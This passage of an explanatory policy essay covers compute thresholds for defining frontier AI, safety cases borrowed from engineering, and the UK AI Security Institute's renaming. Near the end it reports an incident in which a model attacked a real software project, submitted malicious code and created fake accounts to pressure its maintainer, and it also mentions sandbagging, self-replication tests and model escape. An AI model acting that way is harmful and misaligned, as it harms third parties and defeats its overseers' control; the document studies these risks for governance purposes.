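| Comparison (Frontier Model Forum, Bletchley) | No | No | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, original | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act, amended | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's federal draft (compute test only) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Presumed, but the developer can contest it | Only if the Commission designates it | Only if the Commission designates it | Presumed |

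SB 53 classifies all four of these models the opposite way from the danger-based definition. These are deliberately awkward cases, and the two definitions would classify a huge, dangerous model the same way. But the distilled model is easy to build once the larger model exists, and only the original RAISE Act explicitly addressed it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification on Twitter that this figure includes later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

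This does not exempt Anthropic from the law. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained one frontier model, and a commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic would then still have its general duties, but for a model below that threshold it would not have the duties that apply model by model, such as the report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model. A developer efficient enough to keep all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

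### Can a threshold be repaired?

The best argument for a compute threshold is still that people can apply it. A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross the threshold, and a regulator can check the answer without having to show how dangerous the model is. Under a law based on danger, regulators would have to show that a model was dangerous before they could require the tests that might establish whether it is. This is a good reason to use compute as a first filter, but a weaker reason to use compute alone or to leave the threshold unchanged for years.

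Anthropic called a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside the scope of regulation. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

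The falling threshold proposed in the 2023 paper would have produced about the same tenfold cut after three years. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 should fall to 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. It reaches 10^25 in three years if *g* is about 2.15, which means that each year developers need a little less than half the previous year's compute for the same result. If progress is faster than that, even 10^25 would now be too high.

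David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. He put the leading models at around 10^27 and warned that a limit 100 times lower would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He said this four days before Kaplan's disclosure, which makes 10^27 a poor guide to where dangerous capabilities begin. His concern about smaller developers is more serious, since a falling threshold will cover more of them every year. Legislators could limit the burden by also considering a developer's size, preferably measured by its spending on compute, as in the original RAISE Act.

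Regularly lowering the threshold also requires someone with the power to do it. In the United States, Congress can set a broad definition and let an agency fill in the details, but *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports that agencies estimate six months to more than four years for a new rule. The Food and Drug Administration's average is 3.5 years. At the rate of progress in the example above, a threshold would be almost 15 times too high by the end of a process that long. However, Congress can authorise quicker updates, and agencies can sometimes skip the usual consultation in an emergency.

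A definition could also use a measure other than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers pace their progress partly by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objected that this measure omits what reinforcement learning adds. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring. The two companies were discussing voluntary limits, but a legal definition based on such tests would be much closer to the one from 2023 and would share its drawback, which is that nobody can test a model before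 training it.

Of the laws in force, the EU's comes closest to solving the problem. Its threshold settles most cases with little effort, and the Commission and developers can correct it when it wrongly includes or excludes a model. The paper called for a proxy that regulators would refine as they learned more, and the EU law keeps that feature even though it never mentions frontier AI. California and New York kept the label and the number, but their legislatures must act to correct any misclassification.

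### What became of the paper's proposals

After defining frontier AI in their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments help develop safety standards, give regulators a clear view of what developers are doing, and make sure that developers comply.

The second proposal, which included disclosure rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, has fared best. Brookings lists all three among the main elements of SB 53. But legislators weakened the reporting requirement. According to the analysis for the California State Assembly, they narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, so a developer may not have to report some near misses.

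SB 53 departs further from the paper on standards. The paper proposed that experts, academics and consumer representatives take part in writing them, and anticipated that they would become binding over time. SB 53 instead requires each large developer to write and follow its own framework. The companies therefore decide most of what they must comply with, although they have to publish it.

The paper also outlined standards under which developers would assess their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, and keep a model off the market if it posed severe risks that they could not reduce with enough confidence. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess risks, but it does not require an outside audit or forbid developers from releasing a model they have found to be dangerous. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier proposals would have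 required outside audits and, for some systems, a "kill switch".

For enforcement, *Frontier AI Regulation* considers fines, a supervisory authority and licences. California and New York chose fines. The EU went further and allowed the Commission to demand information, order changes and take a model off the market. None of the three jurisdictions requires a licence.

The lack of licences is the most visible difference from the paper, but it is not clear evidence of dilution. The paper said that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and reserved it for a time when there was evidence of large-scale danger and other rules seemed inadequate. The lack of outside examination is harder to reconcile with the paper, because without it a government has to rely largely on developers to say when that time has come.

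## Safety cases: a method adopted in part

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades. In 2024, AI researchers proposed that developers of advanced models write them too, partly because earlier proposals had been vague about what a developer should have to show. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) criticized *Frontier AI Regulation* for asking for evidence "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability" without explaining what this meant. The idea soon appeared in the work of developers and government researchers and in an international report. In 2026, three researchers from the older field replied that AI researchers had kept the name and the definition but left out much of the method.

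### How engineers use safety cases

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains why other industries followed. Companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules did not encourage companies to examine everything that could go wrong. A safety case lets the company choose its safety measures but makes it responsible for showing that they are enough. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. In nuclear power, for instance, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence.

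Buhl and colleagues take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, so the ministry's version is the natural baseline for AI. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's guidance for equipment projects, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument must also be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

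Before engineers can argue that a system is safe, they have to identify its *hazards*, or potential sources of harm. They remove a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, and someone with the authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the UK this risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the company has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

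A hypothetical pump feeds morphine into a patient's vein, and its manufacturer claims that it is acceptably safe for adults on a staffed hospital ward. One hazard is an overdose, which could happen if a nurse types 50 instead of 5. The designers therefore limit the hourly dose. They then have a more specific claim to defend, that the pump will never exceed this limit, whatever the nurse types.

The designers' evidence that patients are safe from an overdose is a test in which technicians entered 1,000 excessive doses and the pump refused them all. In the argument, the designers have to explain why this result supports the claim. They might say that the technicians tried every way of entering a dose, that the pumps they tested ran the same software as the ones on sale, and that the limit is too low to endanger an adult. A reviewer can then challenge each step, for example by pointing out that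 a nurse could select the wrong drug from the menu, one with a higher limit. The test results would still be accurate, but they would no longer show that patients are safe from an overdose, so the designers might make the pump scan a barcode on the syringe.

The case also states where it applies, because a dose below the adult limit could be fatal if a hospital moves the pump to a children's ward. A software update would call for new tests, and the manufacturer would have to address a report of an overdose on any ward as counter-evidence.

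Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, broad goals branch into narrower ones, and the branches end in evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

In the ministry's guidance, work on a safety case begins at the concept stage, so that it can influence the design. The makers of the pump would think about typing errors before they chose a keypad. Project teams then issue reports at set points, such as before user trials, production and entry into service. Each report summarises the case as it stands at that point, while the case itself contains the whole argument and all the evidence. Teams keep the case up to date while the equipment is in use. The case also has to cover disposal, which teams should consider from the start so that they do not build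 in materials that nobody can later remove safely.

### Paper safety

The best-known failure of the method is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression, where the crew could not reach. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, traced the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards.

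BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had finished a safety case for it about 18 months before the fire. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's findings that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew that it existed. According to Haddon-Cave's speech, 40% of the risks had no proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, found that BAE Systems had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards it had left open.

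Haddon-Cave called this culture "paper safety", because people put producing documents about safety ahead of safety itself. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the case was written to confirm this. Other military safety cases had similar faults. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the procedure rather than the content. Elaborate diagrams made readers overconfident. Much of this resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, although the concealment at BAE Systems went further.

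Haddon-Cave still considered the method invaluable if people used it properly. He recommended that the armed forces write shorter cases themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In its 2024 guidance, the ministry still uses the old name but asks authors to report any counter-evidence they find, which serves the same purpose.

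### The move to AI

Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems in a particular setting are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In their framework, a developer first describes what it wants to deploy and where. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as a model escaping from the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the whole system into parts and argues that neither the parts alone nor their interactions are likely to produce those outcomes.

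The paper sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons to believe that a diamond is safe from theft. The potential robber may be an infant (*inability*), in jail (*control*) or someone who does not steal (*trustworthiness*), or the head of a security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (*deference*). For an AI system, deference means trusting another AI system's judgment that it is safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability and to need the other arguments as models became more powerful.

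Buhl and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and included Markus Anderljung, who was also lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and explain how it differs from a frontier safety policy. Suppose a developer's policy allows it to release any model that scores below 50% on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. A score of 40% shows that releasing the model complies with the policy. A safety case must also justify the policy by explaining why a model with that score is safe enough to release.

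According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK's AI institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers then wrote sketches and templates for particular risks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frontier safety policies. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, used both papers to define the term in 2025. Within about a year, the two papers had become the standard account of safety cases for people who work on advanced AI. None of the AI work that Feakins and colleagues surveyed had gone through formal peer review.

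### Arguing that a model cannot help hackers

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), some of them from the UK institute, worked out one of these arguments in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They showed how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

The argument starts with the easiest ways of causing harm, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the template's example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that its model cannot make this person as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

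To test this without attacking a real power grid, the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The developer must show that a model which fails these exercises would also be of little help in a real attack. It also needs to know how well real apprentices do, so that it can compare the model's score with theirs.

The model then attempts the exercises and scores below the apprentices. Before relying on this result, the developer has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability by giving it good prompts, suitable tools and, where necessary, further training on similar tasks. The developer should also address the possibility that the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The template records *defeaters*, which are ways the argument could fail. One is that testers under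 commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model is bad at.

A developer that publishes only the model's score leaves out most of this reasoning, and readers cannot tell which parts the developer has checked. The template makes each assumption explicit, as a safety case should.

Goemans and colleagues offered their inability argument as a proof of concept. They did not think that a complete safety case, covering every risk over a frontier model's whole life, was feasible in 2024. An inability argument stops working once a model passes the tests for dangerous skills. Clymer and colleagues expected this to happen by the time AI could automate half of all cognitive work, because such systems would probably have some of those skills.

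### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, long a centre of research on safety cases. They object mainly that AI researchers use safety cases to decide whether to release a finished model, whereas engineers use them from the start to make a system safer. Clymer and colleagues say they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", although they add that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to use because its makers took careful decisions throughout its development. The tests before release are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

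For AI, this would mean asking before training whether to remove material about weapons from the data, or whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues sketch such an argument for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model picks up dangerous knowledge from its training data, which is too large for the developer to filter completely. Training with human feedback teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but imperfectly, so the developer adds another layer of safety training. The developer then documents the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it.

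This objection is largely right, because under the ministry's guidance a safety case should influence the design, and a case begun after training cannot. It can still stop a dangerous release, but the Nimrod shows what can go wrong when a safety case is started late. One trap described in Haddon-Cave's speech, taken from the York engineer Tim Kelly, is the "apologetic" safety case, which avoids uncomfortable truths so that nobody has to redesign the product. A company that has just paid for a large training run will also be tempted to avoid them.

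The AI papers did keep much of the work that comes after release. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor AI systems continuously and revoke their certification if new evidence undermines the safety case. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt a model and equip it with tools. If the model's capabilities exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

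A second objection is that some arguments are missing. The template for cyberattacks has a separate claim about new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. Goemans and colleagues support this claim with evidence that the developer will watch for such attacks, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. The missing argument matters because these measures keep people safe only if new attacks develop slowly enough for the developer to react. The template lists this problem as a defeater, along with the strong incentives against shutting down a profitable model, but does not resolve it.

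This is a weak criticism of the whole template, though. Most of the other claims have explicit arguments, and Feakins and colleagues' own worked example also ends in goals that rest directly on evidence, although their diagram can mark where a claim should have a statement of confidence. The diagram's appearance matters less than whether someone has written down the reasoning that a reviewer would want to question.

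Feakins and colleagues also criticise Clymer and colleagues for proposing to turn safety cases into "hard standards", or fixed requirements. Industries adopted safety cases partly because fixed rules had served them badly, so this could bring back the problem safety cases were meant to solve. But Clymer and colleagues want each rule to come with the argument that justifies it. One of their examples is Anthropic's rule that it will take specific measures to protect a model from theft if the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. The argument is that a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself, or if the company has secured it and monitors it well. If the argument fails, the company knows it has to change the rule. Clymer and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about how far to take this. Its summary recommends hard standards "where appropriate", while the fuller text recommends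 them wherever possible. Feakins and colleagues themselves would like the AI industry to have standards like those car makers follow. The danger is that companies will keep applying a rule after forgetting the reason for it.

The dispute over "risk cases" involves two meanings of the term. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace the safety case with a risk case written by the armed forces and their regulator. Clymer and colleagues cite his proposal but use the name for a document that accompanies the safety case, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. A regulator would read both documents and decide, as in a trial. The International AI Safety Report cited this recommendation. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them.

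This is a clear example of altered adoption, but the alteration may be an improvement. The ministry's rejection of Haddon-Cave's version is weak evidence about whether an opposing document would work. Both versions are meant to stop authors from assuming that a system is safe, and a second team with a reason to find faults seems more likely to achieve this than a new title on the first team's document. Kelly's list of traps includes a shortage of people with the skills to challenge a safety case, and outside experts would fill that gap. The AI researchers would have avoided confusion by choosing another name.

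Clymer and colleagues also narrowed the method to catastrophes, whereas the ministry's guidance covers every risk a project identifies. They did this openly and noted that others might use the term for harms such as bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that the threshold of catastrophe is hard to apply to causes. A model that pursues the wrong goal might do little harm in one setting and a great deal in another, and it is unclear when the wrong goal becomes a hazard that the safety case must address.

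An altered version can also change how people see the original. A 2025 paper by Dillon Bowen and colleagues claims that under a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard, a developer needs only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable, since the ministry expects safety work to continue until it retires the equipment. They suspect, but cannot show, that Bowen and colleagues got this impression from the AI papers.

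### Does the record of other industries carry over?

The critique matters most for the argument that justified borrowing the method. Feakins and colleagues set it out as follows:

- *Fact:* Other industries have used safety cases where failures can kill people.
- *Premise:* Those industries offer useful techniques that people can transfer to frontier AI.
- *Conclusion:* Developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.
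- *Condition:* If developers do not transfer any of the relevant techniques, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

In that event, Feakins and colleagues say, researchers should find another description for their work, which is presenting evidence at deployment that a system is safe. Evidence for a different method with the same name does not support theirs, just as trials of one drug would not support a different drug with the same name.

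The condition describes an extreme case that has not occurred. Feakins and colleagues accept that every article they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some way, and the cyberattack template clearly uses several of its techniques. The argument is more useful as a claim about degree, that AI developers can rely less on the method's record elsewhere when they adopt less of it.

Defenders of the AI papers can also point out that the field is very young. Its main papers appeared in 2024 and presented their examples as sketches and templates. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, published in 2025 by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute, does discuss steps during development and asks how far current training methods reward deceptive behaviour. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find little detail in it. They object to its suggestion that a developer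 could write a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because this would split a process whose stages affect one another. The ministry's own practice suggests that such a split can work. Its projects produce separate reports for separate stages and separate cases for parts of a system, and the guidance requires them to fit together. Hilton and colleagues' proposal would need the same requirement.

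More fundamentally, engineers disagree about how well safety cases work. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that they often leave out important dangers and that assessors may not notice. Sujan et al. (2016) report that studies, including one by Leveson, found a lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee an industry. In *Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that one of Leveson's statements conflicts with published data, for example from North Sea oil and gas, and that her paper gives too much weight to the Nimrod aircraft.

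Buhl and colleagues were open about this uncertainty. They wrote that most practitioners consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence for it, and cited work by Ibrahim Habli, who later co-wrote the 2026 critique. Habli had explored the question in a paper with the title *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*

This weakens both the case for borrowing the method and the critique. If nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents, nobody can say which of their components are responsible. Feakins and colleagues can show that the AI version differs from the original, but not that it would work worse. The AI researchers need reasons that do not depend on the record of other industries, and Buhl and colleagues offer some. An explicit argument makes gaps in reasoning easier to find, and it shows what else a developer must reconsider when one safeguard fails. To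 get these benefits, a developer needs a written argument but does not have to copy everything else that engineers do.

Some people in AI safety would rather drop the name "safety case". In a 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should publish risk reports instead. Anthropic now calls some of its documents Risk Reports. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, he is criticising the same tendency towards paper safety that engineers have long complained about.

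### A safety case without the name

The EU, by contrast, adopted much of the substance of a safety case without using the name. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in final form in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 7.2 of its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies to the most capable models, those with systemic risk, requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

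This requires more than publishing test results. The developer has to defend a conclusion about safety, as the maker of the pump does, and say what would overturn it. The second part is especially close to engineering practice. Using the pump on a children's ward would overturn the conclusion that it is safe, and the release of new tools might do the same for a model if they let it carry out attacks it could not manage in testing.

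The rest of the code provides other components. As set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, it commits developers to identify systemic risks through a structured process, describe how each could lead to harm, and specify in advance what level of risk they will accept. On this basis, they must decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model, and they must apply safeguards throughout its life. They must justify the decision in a Model Report before putting the model on the market, and keep the report up to date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

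| Component | AI papers of 2024 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic search for hazards | Yes, mostly for catastrophes | Yes, for systemic risks |
| Stated setting and limits | Yes | Yes, including when the justification would fail |
| Explicit reasoning from evidence to claims | Yes, with some gaps | A detailed justification, in whatever form the developer chooses |
| Influence on design | Mentioned, with little detail | Safeguards and decisions cover development, but the report is due only before release |
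| Upkeep after release | Yes | Yes |

Judged by its components, the code is about as close to the engineers' method as the papers that use the name. It gives more weight to development, because developers must consider the risks when they decide whether to continue building a model, but it is weaker on the argument. A developer could meet Measure 7.2 with a full safety case, in which every claim rests on evidence and reasoning that a reviewer can examine. It could also describe its tests at length, add a paragraph concluding that the risks are acceptable, and call this a detailed justification. Buhl and colleagues would not accept the second document as a safety case, because it does not explain why the tests are enough.

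The European Commission's AI Office receives the reports and will have to decide what counts as detailed. If it checks only for the required headings, developers will have little reason to write more, and the EU could end up with paper safety under another name. An official who instead asks why a test result supports the developer's conclusion would require the central component of a safety case, even if neither side uses the term.

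## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The minister in charge said its work would not change, but his department also announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The institute's founding documents and published research largely explain the contradiction. The institute has dropped bias, which was in its written remit but made up only a small part of its published work. It has expanded its research on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, which was already part of both its remit and its published work.

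### Four names in two years

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, with a definition of frontier AI based on danger, and the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The organisation's duties arguably changed more when it became the AI Safety Institute than when it became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the earlier taskforce had been researching and testing AI safety, looking for new uses of AI in the public sector, and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. The institute took over only the safety research and testing, while the science department kept the other work.

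### The remit of November 2023

The founding paper gives the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute would not regulate AI or certify any model as safe. Its early tests would cover four areas:

- *Dangerous uses:* whether a model could help people commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run disinformation campaigns.
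- *Effects on society:* psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy.
- *Safeguards:* whether a determined attacker could get round a model's protections.
- *Loss of control:* whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

Ministers described the remit just as broadly. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. A statement to the UK Parliament used very similar words.

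The founding paper also defines "AI safety" and "AI security", and puts both in the institute's scope. "AI safety" means understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. Under these definitions, it is a security problem if a thief copies a model from a company's servers, and a safety problem if the model then helps someone make a nerve agent.

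### The announcements of February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In 2023 the government would have called most of these safety risks. Kyle used "security" to mean national security and protection from crime, so the new label did not have the meaning the founding paper had given it.

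The press release announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ministers continued to warn about loss of control. In the Munich speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. His written statement of 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (2025), warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kyle (2025) repeated the warning the same day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology.

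Officials have given different accounts of how much changed. In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The written statement said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But in December 2025 the institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

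The government's description of what it was excluding also made the change look smaller. Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's scientists were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". That task was never in the founding paper, which instead included testing for biased outputs, for example by checking whether a model gives worse medical advice when the patient is a woman. The paper didn't mention freedom of speech either, although its plans to study disinformation and trust in institutions touched on the subject. Of the two exclusions, only the one about bias clearly removed something from the written remit.

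### The objection and the government's answer

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected the same day. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and said the government risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the AI institute. It was unclear whether anyone else now planned to address them. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes more of the statement, which accepts that national security is an essential duty of government but says somebody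 still needs to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

Kyle's letter to Onwurah did not mention the Ada Lovelace Institute, but it said the department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the country adopts AI safely and responsibly. Kyle added that the change brought the institute into line with what the public would expect of it.

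There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. The founding paper says that only governments can test for some risks to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Universities and charities can study bias without that knowledge, but they usually lack the institute's access to leading models before release. The same paper also criticised the lack of any way for outsiders to verify the tests that AI companies ran on themselves. Kyle's letter names two programmes that deal with bias but does not say that either will test unreleased models for it, so it only partly answers Birtwistle.

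### The work before and after

The table compares the founding remit and the February 2025 announcements with the institute's research since then.

| Subject | Founding remit | Announcements of February 2025 | Research since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Main focus | More tests, and harder ones |
| Other crime | Barely mentioned | New team | Fraud, child sexual abuse material |
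| Loss of control | Included | Kept | Much more research and funding |
| Persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | Large experiments |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | No project listed |
| Other effects on society | Included | Not mentioned | Overreliance on AI, jobs, attachment to chatbots |

The institute did some work on bias in its first months. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute warns of LLM dangers* reported early findings that language models could produce biased outcomes, and by February 2024 the institute had hired a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. But it soon gave the subject less attention. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, describes tests of cyber skills, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. That same month, nine months before it was renamed, the institute said it wanted to develop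 tests "with an emphasis on national security-related risks", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from before the name change, and none mentions bias in its title or summary. The institute withholds some results, mainly because they are sensitive, but a study of bias is less likely to be sensitive than one of nerve agents.

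The institute also continued other social research that few people would expect from its new name. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, includes a team on human influence, which studies how chatbots persuade people and whether users become emotionally dependent on them. It also announces new work on "societal resilience", covering people's overreliance on AI, disruption to the labour market and unstable interactions between AI agents. Beaumont reports that the institute's first paper in the journal *Science* described an experiment on persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. In 2026 the institute published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work.

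The clearest growth is in research on loss of control. The institute already studied this in 2024, partly through its safety case research. In its first trends report, in December 2025, the institute said that success rates on its tests of whether models could copy themselves had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although no model had yet tried to do so spontaneously. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the project aims to understand and reduce risks such as unintended autonomous behaviour and loss of control. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including money from partners, and had chosen its first 60 research projects. The institute's earlier grants for "systemic AI safety" totalled at most £4 million, with 20 recipients limited to £200,000 each.

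An accident in July 2026 led to revealing work by the institute on alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as people intend. During a test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

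To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They read the model's reasoning as it worked and asked it directly what the test allowed. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to believe nothing is real.

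This incident was an attack on a real target, but it had no human attacker. Neither label fits it well, because in everyday use security is about people who mean harm and safety is more often about accidents.

The institute's cyber research has also expanded. In spring 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made significant progress on multi-step simulated cyberattacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In May it reported that, in one set of its cyber tests, the length of the tasks leading models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. The name "Security Institute" describes this work best, but cyber research was part of the remit from the beginning.

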